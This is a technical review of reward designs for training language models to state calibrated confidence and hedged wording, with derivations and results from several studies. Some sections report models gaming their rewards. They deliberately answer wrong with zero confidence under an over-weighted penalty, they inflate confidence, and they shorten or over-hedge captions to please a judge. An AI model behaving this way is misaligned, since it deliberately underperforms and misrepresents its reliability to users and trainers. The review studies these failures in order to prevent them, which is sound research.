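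Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis, which made its responses less than half as long.

### Overconfidence from rewarding correctness alone

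In the table, correctness-only training lowers ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rises by 23 points, not because the model states lower confidence. Adding accuracy and ECE implies that mean confidence rises from about 93% to 100%. An AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with a model that states the same number for nearly every answer. On the six other datasets, accuracy barely changes, so the same inflation raises ECE.

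The reward for correctness does not require this confidence, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that the reward does nothing to discourage confident errors either.

Other experiments had similar results. In Tan and colleagues' ranking of eight rewards, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The ranking was similar across datasets and on three small models, except in one run where many answers had an invalid format. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

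Ma and colleagues also prove that a model earns the maximum reward under such training when it puts all its probability on one response. They conclude that training must end there, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. Rewarding correctness alone therefore commonly produces overconfidence but does not make it inevitable.

### Adding a confidence bonus to RLCR

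Suppose a developer adds a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence to the RLCR reward, so that the bonus can never exceed $b$. The expected reward becomes

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2 + bc.$$

Its derivative is $-2(c-p) + b$, which is zero at

$$c = p + \frac{b}{2}.$$

If that is above 1, the best confidence is 1.

| True chance of being right | Best confidence, $b$ = 0 | $b$ = 0.1 | $b$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
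| 30% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Capping the confidence bonus at 0.1 limits the shift in the confidence that earns the most reward to at most 0.05, and a cap of 0.5 limits it to at most 0.25. If the model is otherwise rewarded only for correctness, only the KL penalty limits the effect of the bonus. Rewarding stated probabilities for matching outcomes adds another limit, because each further step away from the true probability lowers the reward by more than the last. A smaller cap therefore means less inflation even without a KL penalty.

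A small shift mostly preserves the ranking of answers, but a large one erases the differences in stated confidence among the answers most likely to be right. With $b$ at 0.5, every answer with at least a 75% chance of being right gets a stated confidence of 100%.

The limit of $b/2$ holds only if the bonus grows in proportion to stated confidence. If the model instead gets a lump sum of 0.1 for stating 90% or more, moving from an honest $p$ to 0.9 lowers the expected reward before the bonus by $(0.9-p)^2$, which is less than 0.1 whenever $p$ is above 58%. The model would then earn more by stating 90% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. In general, a bonus capped at $C$ can never make a shift larger than $\sqrt{C}$ profitable, because the shift would lose more than the whole bonus. The largest possible shift is 0.32 for a cap of 0.1 and 0.71 for a cap of 0.5.

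These limits apply only to the number that the reward scores. If the model states a probability at the end but earns the bonus for writing "definitely" earlier, the squared error doesn't penalize that word unless the developer also converts the wording into a probability. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation would also distort the result, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

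### When a wrong answer becomes the better deal

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards encourage neither false confidence nor deliberately wrong answers. As in the expected-reward check, a right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$.

For honesty to pay, the expected reward must peak at $c = p$, so its slope there must be zero:

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

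In addition, $f$ must never fall as confidence rises and $g$ must never rise. RLCR passes, since $f'(c) = 2(1-c)$ and $g'(c) = -2c$.

For effort to be worthwhile, an honest model's expected reward, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, must not fall as its answers improve. The derivative of this reward is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the honesty condition cancels the other two terms. A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated at the same confidence. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, a developer needs to check this only at zero confidence.

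If the squared error has weight $k$, a right answer earns $1 - k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-kc^2$. At zero confidence, these rewards are $1-k$ and 0, so the condition holds only if $k$ is at most 1. RLCR uses $k = 1$, the largest weight that meets the condition.

With $k = 2$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1).$$

An honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever $p$ is below 50%. At a 30% chance of success, for example, it earns −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns more by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. For other weights $k$ above 1, the threshold for $p$ is $1 - 1/k$.

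To see whether models exploit this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy for some of the datasets.

| Test questions | Correctness only | $k$ = 1 (RLCR's reward) | $k$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
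| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, which removes source paragraphs at random, doubling the weight reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This would be expected if the model stopped attempting questions it was likely to get wrong. On DeepMath, it stopped attempting questions altogether. In runs like these, the model might answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

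Yet the same reward did no visible harm on BigMath, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues don't settle when the problem appears. It may not always appear because training can reinforce giving up with low confidence only if the model tries it, and some models rarely do. One successful run doesn't prove that a reward is safe, since a model may still learn to give up this way on another dataset.

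The logarithmic score has a similar loophole when combined with a correctness reward. If the score has a weight of 1, a model with less than about a 65% chance of success gets more reward by deliberately answering wrong with near-zero confidence than by trying. At that weight, accuracy on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions fell to 2%. A small weight and a minimum stated confidence together close the loophole. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate wrong answers with a weight of 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%.

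### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, build on the simpler rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which penalizes wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$ and doesn't penalize declining. They point out that a penalty of $L$ gives the same incentive as partial credit of $L/(1+L)$ for declining, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to a credit of 0.75. Models and people may find the credit easier to understand.

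They recommend stating the scoring rule in the question and tested this on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 without being told the rule and 0.18 when the prompt included an equivalent rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero even though the prompt gave the rule, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

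Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the model would do worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But it raised the model's score under the stated penalty of 1 from 0.18 to 0.30. These tests used finished models, so they show how scoring affects which methods look good, not what training on the penalties would do.

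A single penalty creates only one threshold, but many of them together form a proper scoring rule. Imagine a bet at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. Each bet pays 1 if the answer is right and costs $t/(1-t)$ if it is wrong, and a model that states confidence $c$ accepts every bet with a threshold below $c$. If $w(t)$ is the weight of each bet, the total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

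Tan and colleagues prove that any positive, continuous weighting makes it best to state the true probability, provided the first integral is finite. The weighting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which is the RLCR reward.

Other weightings let a developer penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Equal weights give $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, overstating confidence by 0.3 then lowers the expected reward by 0.16, while understating it by 0.3 lowers the reward by 0.06. Under RLCR, both errors lower it by 0.09. The equal-weight reward suits settings where overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. It meets both of Tan and colleagues' conditions, which remove the incentive to answer badly but can't guarantee that training will go well. In their runs, it lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath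 questions from 53% to 33%.

### Scoring confidence after the answer is fixed

Another way to prevent deliberate wrong answers is to leave the answer out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first and then treats that answer as part of the prompt. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number earns a reward. The model can't improve its score by changing the answer, so the method can use the logarithmic score without a correctness reward. It clips the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty for an error would be infinite.

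They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on TriviaQA and, in a separate run, on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers. They then tested the model trained on TriviaQA on medical exam questions (MedQA) and CommonsenseQA without further training.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
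| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% before and after training. In the same comparison, Leng and colleagues' preference-based methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA (0.019), but did much worse on MedQA (0.210).

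ECE fell to 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B, although AUROC was close to 0.9 for all three.

Rewarding Doubt suits a developer whose model already gives good answers and only needs its confidence corrected. It doesn't teach the model to answer better, so a developer who also wants more accurate answers needs a reward like RLCR's or a second stage of training.

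### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Right answers tend to be more confident than wrong ones, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises the model's average confidence. But calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average.

Their derivation treats the accuracy that confidence has to match as fixed, but an update for accuracy raises it too. On a single question, the rise in average confidence is proportional to the covariance between correctness and confidence, which equals

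$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}}\bigr),$$

where $\bar c$ is mean confidence. The rise in accuracy is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Since the difference between two mean confidences can't exceed 1, confidence can't rise faster than accuracy, and the gap between them doesn't widen. The conflict is real for a fixed target, but the argument doesn't show that better accuracy makes calibration worse.

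The evidence that calibration rewards reduce accuracy is also mixed. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared it with a GRPO model that was rewarded for correctness and asked for its confidence. On the 2024 AIME competition, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, a difference of about two of the exam's 30 problems. On three larger or easier sets of mathematics problems, RLCR was 1.6 to 3 points more accurate than the GRPO model. Accuracy losses were more consistent in programming, including a drop from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench.

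*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* repeats the mathematics comparison with the same starting model and training data. Across eight benchmarks, accuracy averaged 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with correctness-only training. Training for calibration doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, but it may, so a developer should check.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration only to the stated-confidence tokens. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO reached 41.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.188. When they removed the separation, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

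DCPO's calibration reward, however, penalizes the absolute gap between stated confidence and a target, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper score. The target mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group, so it is less noisy than a single outcome. Suppose the mix is half and half, the group is large and 70% of its answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell whether its answer is right, it minimizes the average absolute gap by stating 0.85, but it minimizes the average squared gap by stating the true probability, 0.70. Squaring the gap would therefore remove the incentive to exaggerate while keeping the less noisy target.

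### Models that seldom state low confidence

Even a proper score can reward only the confidences that a model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values. At a rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight responses would include none with a confidence below 0.5.

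The paper shows how this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If the model states a better value only 1% of the time, the push toward it is ninety times weaker than the push toward an equally good value that it states 90% of the time. If one value has a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the pushes on all values together can't exceed $2\varepsilon$ in size. A model that almost always says 95% will therefore be slow to learn to say 30%, however much higher the reward for 30% is.

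Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC did not rise because the model moved between a few high confidence values instead of learning to make that distinction. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath mathematics benchmark than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

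The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and check them.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 or 0). A right answer to a question that the model solves 40% of the time gets 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.2.
3. Draw equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model practices the whole range.
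4. Train the model to state the target on every response, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only in correct ones.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics benchmarks | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| Eight general benchmarks | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

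The same stage also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other methods, including DCPO and Rewarding Doubt. But without reinforcement learning afterward, AUROC on the general benchmarks was only 0.612, below the untrained model's 0.657.

The RLCR researchers also tried a short fine-tuning stage, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration but lowered accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8%, from 50.9% with plain RLCR. CalibSFT uses only the model's own responses, which may be why it avoided such a loss.

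Before training with any of these rewards, a developer can sample a few hundred responses and plot the stated confidences. If almost none are below 50%, the model first needs training on examples with low stated confidence.

### Answer keys and open-ended work

All these methods need a grader to mark each training answer right or wrong, and the model learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. The HotpotQA experiment with RLCR required an exact match with the key, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. Rewarding Doubt accepted a TriviaQA answer if its word-overlap score with the key was above one half, which can also accept wrong answers. Tan and colleagues warn that such grading mistakes can bias the confidence a model learns. Their theory also assumes that every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, which isn't true of much useful writing.

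Calibration gets worse on questions unlike those used in training. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on the six other datasets. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%. Even the six other datasets were question sets with answer keys, and the models tested had at most about 9 billion parameters.

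Rewarding Doubt includes a small step towards longer answers. A model trained to rate single facts from QAMPARI had an ECE of 0.18 when rating a whole list of answers. That is far better than the untrained model's 0.53, but worse than the 0.11 of a model trained on lists.

Most advice, analysis and long reports have no answer key, so a model that is well calibrated on quizzes may not be well calibrated on them. A developer has to test calibration on the intended work. For example, the developer can have the model attach probabilities to individual claims in a sample of its reports, ask experts to check those claims without seeing the probabilities, and calculate ECE and AUROC from the probabilities and the experts' verdicts.

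## Rewarding hedged wording without rewarding vagueness

Training on stated probabilities applies to numerical confidence, but most answers express doubt in words. Rewarding a model for hedging encourages it to hedge everything, and a judge that deducts points for false claims can have the same effect.

### How hedging everything satisfies a judge

Suppose a judge takes off one point for each false claim and does nothing else. An unhedged claim with probability $p$ of being right loses $1-p$ points on average. "The awning may be red or brown" loses less on average than "The awning is red", because it is false only if the awning is some third color. Not mentioning the awning loses nothing. The model therefore scores highest by committing to as little as possible.

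Models that write long image captions can avoid errors by hedging or by saying less, and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses both. Its comparison runs used GRPO to train a version of Qwen3-VL-32B, with a judge that gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. The judge was told to penalize hedging when the image was clear, but the model learned to write much shorter captions instead. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's average score on a captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and its score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

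The paper proposes having the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then check each one against the image. In the simpler of the method's two versions, the reward is 1 minus the share of differences on which the model's caption is wrong, with serious errors weighted more. Omitted details count as errors. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of the full one. The judge accepts a hedge if the image is unclear but counts it as an error if the image settles the question.

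### A penalty that counts hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* adds a second safeguard after the judge has finished. If a caption has $L$ words and $n$ hedges, its reward $R$ becomes

$$R \times e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n-\lfloor L/90\rfloor)}.$$

A caption can include one hedge per 90 words without losing any reward. Each additional hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 270-word caption can therefore include three hedges without penalty, and five more would reduce its reward to about 60.7% of the original.

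Unlike the judge, this formula doesn't use the image. It counts matches with a fixed list of phrases, such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell". It therefore penalizes eight honest hedges about a foggy photograph as much as eight evasive ones about a clear photograph. The list also contains "about" and "around", so a developer who reuses it should check that "a scarf around her neck" doesn't count as a hedge.

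The formula can strongly discourage honest doubt. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the caption has one serious error, for a reward of 0.9. Another detail is unclear in the image, and the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. If the judge can tell when the guess is wrong, stating it flatly earns $0.8 + 0.1p$ on average. A hedge within the allowance keeps the reward at 0.9 if the judge accepts it, but a hedge beyond the allowance lowers it to 0.81. Once the allowance is used up, hedging earns more than guessing only if $p$ is below about 14%, so the model does better to state a guess flatly even if it has a 30% chance of being right.

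The allowance is useful because a model with three unpenalized hedges gains the most reward by using them on the claims most likely to be wrong. However, the number of hedges allowed depends on the caption's length, not on how much of the image is unclear.

In the experiment, hedges made up 1.75% of the words without the penalty and 0.89% with it. The lower rate is about one hedge per 112 words, just within the free allowance. False claims changed little, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. These results can't show whether the penalty removed honest hedges. The benchmark doesn't count a claim as false when the image leaves it undecided, so a guess about an unclear detail wouldn't count as an error even if the caption stated it as fact.

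### Removing criteria that an evasive answer can pass

Developers who use AI judges for open-ended writing often give them a rubric, a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of these rubrics. Its last step removes a criterion if a language model flags it as one that an evasive or weak response could satisfy, or if weaker models' pass rate on it exceeds stronger models' by over 10 percentage points.

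This step removes an easy way to earn reward, since a model can pass a criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. But it carries the same risk as a hedge count, because an honest statement of doubt can look like part of an evasive answer. Comparing models can also remove a useful criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues use five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. If two responses from each model mention that the evidence is thin, the pass rates are 40% and 67%, and the criterion is dropped. That would be a mistake if the stronger model had simply learned to sound sure.

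More specific criteria reduce the risk. The model that applies the rubric receives only the response and one criterion, not the user's question, so it cannot determine whether a hedge is warranted. A criterion such as "Says that no trial has tested this dose in children" specifies which hedge to check for, and a blanket disclaimer would fail it. A second criterion can require the answer to state a well-established fact plainly. Before training, the developer can test the rubric on an answer with the right hedges, one with none and one with hedges everywhere. The first should score highest.

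### Why placement matters to readers

Counting hedges controls how many a model writes, but readers benefit only if the hedges fall on the wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. One player describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that cannot see the target pattern picks one of 24 pieces and places it. The researchers showed 210 people these exchanges from the describer's point of view and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

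Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version. The first used the original messages, which often just repeated the description. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth added hedges to that precise description. In the third, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, they hedged whenever the AI's own probabilities for the 24 pieces were widely spread. The fifth kept the original messages but showed the board.

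| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges placed with the answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges placed by the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

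The gap between right and wrong moves is the most useful measure because a hedge that made people equally wary of every move would not change it. With well-placed hedges, people who couldn't see the board told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, the gap was significantly smaller, by 27.3 points. Those hedges were no better than the description alone, though the 11.5-point drop in the gap between those two conditions was not significant (p = 0.14).

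The next table covers only the moves that received a hedge and compares them with the same moves in the version that has a description but no hedges.

| Hedged moves | Accepted without hedge | Accepted with hedge | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 wrong moves, chosen with the answer key | 59% | 34% | Significant (p = 0.014) |
| 29 wrong moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% | Not significant (p = 0.22) |
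| 13 right moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% | None |

The drop from 87% to 49% is the largest in the table, but it is based on 13 moves and was not tested for significance. Across all correct moves, hedges placed according to the AI's uncertainty lowered acceptance by 18.4 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Such hedges therefore probably reduce acceptance of correct moves, but this is not established.

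In this study, the AI's uncertainty was a very poor guide to which moves were wrong. Of the moves it selected for a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. Poelitz and colleagues found one reason in other tests, where adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the AI's uncertainty, because the AI often became just as sure of a look-alike. A signal that tracked errors better might give better results. The study also measured what people said they would do about recorded moves, and they could not ask the AI questions.

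### Grading words as probabilities

A reward can discourage both "definitely" on a guess and "perhaps" on a known fact if it treats each phrase as a probability. This takes three steps:

1. Collect readings. Show people sentences that contain the phrase and ask how likely they think each statement is to be true.
2. Map the phrase to the average reading, or to a range if readings vary.
3. Score that value against whether the answer was right, or against the model's internal confidence.

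The squared gap between the reading and the outcome works as well here as for stated numbers. Suppose a model can choose from three phrases with readings of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50.

| Phrase | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | above 82.5% |
| "probably" | 0.09 | 0.49 | from 60% to 82.5% |
| "perhaps" | 0.25 | 0.25 | below 60% |

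The boundaries lie halfway between neighboring readings. A model that writes "perhaps" on everything now loses 0.25 on each fact it knows, a hundred times as much as with "definitely". Adding phrases narrows the bands, and phrases with readings below 0.5 would let the model mark answers that are probably wrong. As with stated numbers, the reward must still include points for correctness.

A scorer also needs to treat sentences without any marker as expressing high confidence, since Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers. If the scorer skips these sentences, a model can avoid every loss in the table by dropping its markers, and readers will take its guesses as facts.

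### Faithful wording and accurate wording

The third step has two possible targets. Wording is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and accurate if it matches how often the model is right. These targets are the same only if the model's internal confidence is well calibrated.

Suppose a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 samples on each of 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. Its internal confidence, judged by this agreement, is 90%. A phrase that readers take to mean 90% would be faithful to that confidence but would overstate the model's accuracy by 30 points. To match its accuracy, the phrase would have to convey 60%, which would understate its internal confidence by the same amount.

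A reader deciding whether to check an answer needs a phrase that accurately conveys how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers can reward faithful wording without an answer key, because they can estimate the model's internal confidence from the agreement between its samples. Faithful wording also prevents a model from sounding surer than its samples justify. But it passes on any error in the internal confidence, so a model that is highly confident in a false answer will still state it confidently.

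### Training for faithful wording

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a method that aims mainly at faithfulness and handles numerical and verbal confidence separately. In the first stage, the model gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. The main reward is for matching that score to the model's internal confidence, which the trainer estimates from agreement among sampled answers. Smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration against accuracy, and format.

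The model also predicts how faithful its own numbers are. Let $F$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of the estimate, and $\hat F$ the model's prediction of that share. If an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, the trainer multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by

$$1 + \bigl[1 - (\hat F - F)^2\bigr].$$

If three of four sentences are within 0.1, $F$ is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets a factor of 2, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 1.75. Faithful answers thus count for more when the model accurately predicts how faithful they are.

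The second stage turns numbers into phrases. The researchers combined Tao and colleagues' human ratings of hedges in full sentences with a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, then sorted the phrases by mean rating into bins 0.05 wide. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrote each answer using phrases from the matching bins. Keeping this stage out of training avoids a common failure in which the model repeats one or two stock phrases, which measures of faithfulness don't penalize.

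The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Untrained | Without the self-prediction factor | Full method, numbers | Full method, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With a prompt that asked for precise hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Converting numbers to words lost very little faithfulness. The self-prediction factor seems to matter a great deal for Qwen3-8B, though the researchers report only one training seed, and other seeds might give a different gap.

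Faithful wording was not always useful, because the internal confidence it reflected could be a poor guide to correctness. The trained Llama model's words followed its internal confidence closely, but the mean squared gap between that confidence and correctness was 0.26. The model was right 41% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.41 would have done slightly better, at 0.24. Training without the self-prediction factor made the wording less faithful but reduced the gap to 0.20. Qwen3-8B did better with the full method, with a gap of 0.19 compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence.

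### Rewriting answers to match accuracy

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) aim at accuracy instead, without training the model. They also call the result "faithfulness", but measure it against whether the answer was right.

Their method starts from a confidence estimate for each answer. This can come from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or agreement among 20 sampled answers. Using known results on 30% of the questions, they fit a curve that corrects the average estimate:

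$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\,\text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr).$$

Here $\mu$ is the original estimate, $\mu'$ is the corrected one, and $\text{logit}(\mu)$ is $\ln[\mu/(1-\mu)]$. The fitted numbers $w$ and $b$ stretch and shift the scale. The program then looks up the five phrases whose readings are closest to the corrected estimate, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

The table gives the reduction in calibration error on the other 70% of questions, averaged over five models.

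| Source of the estimate | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the original answer | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 50% | 59% | 45% |

The correction also worked on new subjects. A curve fitted on one dataset lowered the error on the other two, whichever source supplied the estimate.

These gains may not carry over to readers, for two reasons. First, the readings came from three small language models standing in for people, and the same models judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked the readings against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but a phrase that works for these models may work less well for people. Second, calibration error can fall without the wording becoming more informative. If an estimate is unrelated to correctness, the fitted $w$ will be close to zero, and every answer will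 get the same hedge. A developer who uses this method should therefore also check AUROC on the rewritten answers.

### When readers disagree about a phrase

Averaging how readers interpret a phrase hides their disagreement. If an answer is described as "likely", some readers will rely on it and others will look it up. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe each phrase by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a mean $m$ and a concentration that is higher when readers agree more. With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.12 at a concentration of 10 and 0.23 at a concentration of 2.

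They also propose a score, Faithfulness Divergence, that measures how surprising the truth would be to someone who had read the phrase. To compute it, they update the distribution with one more observation, right or wrong, and multiply how far it moves by the concentration. Lower scores are better. The score penalizes a clear, confident error more than a disputed one, which is reasonable for comparing answers after the fact, but it would make a bad reward. The table applies the score to an answer with a 90% chance of being right. The last column gives the squared gap between each reader's interpretation of the phrase and the outcome, averaged over readers.

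| Phrase | Mean reading | Concentration | Average divergence | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and clear | 0.90 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.098 |
| Too cautious | 0.75 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.130 |
| Honest on average, but disputed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.135 |

A model trained to lower the divergence would gain by understating its confidence, and would gain more by choosing phrases that readers interpret differently. The squared gap favors the honest, clear phrase. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the readings, its expected value is

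$$(m-p)^2 + s^2 + p(1-p),$$

so disagreement adds to the loss directly. A phrase that is slightly off can then beat one that is right on average. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, a phrase with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.0125 to the unavoidable loss. A phrase with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.23 adds 0.053.

Context also affects how much confidence a phrase conveys. "I'm fairly sure, though it might have been 1859" contains one marker of confidence and one of doubt, and a table of single phrases has no value for the pair. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues have their readers judge whole answers, and Tao and colleagues' small scoring model also works on full sentences. To build their list of phrases, Yeh and colleagues put each one into several statements that nobody could verify, so that readers' knowledge of the facts wouldn't affect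 their judgments.

Conventions for hedging also differ between cultures and professions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* gives the rewriting model a description of the audience, so the model doesn't need retraining for new readers. The developer still needs to ask those readers how they interpret hedges, because a patient may not understand "possible" in a radiology report the way another radiologist would.
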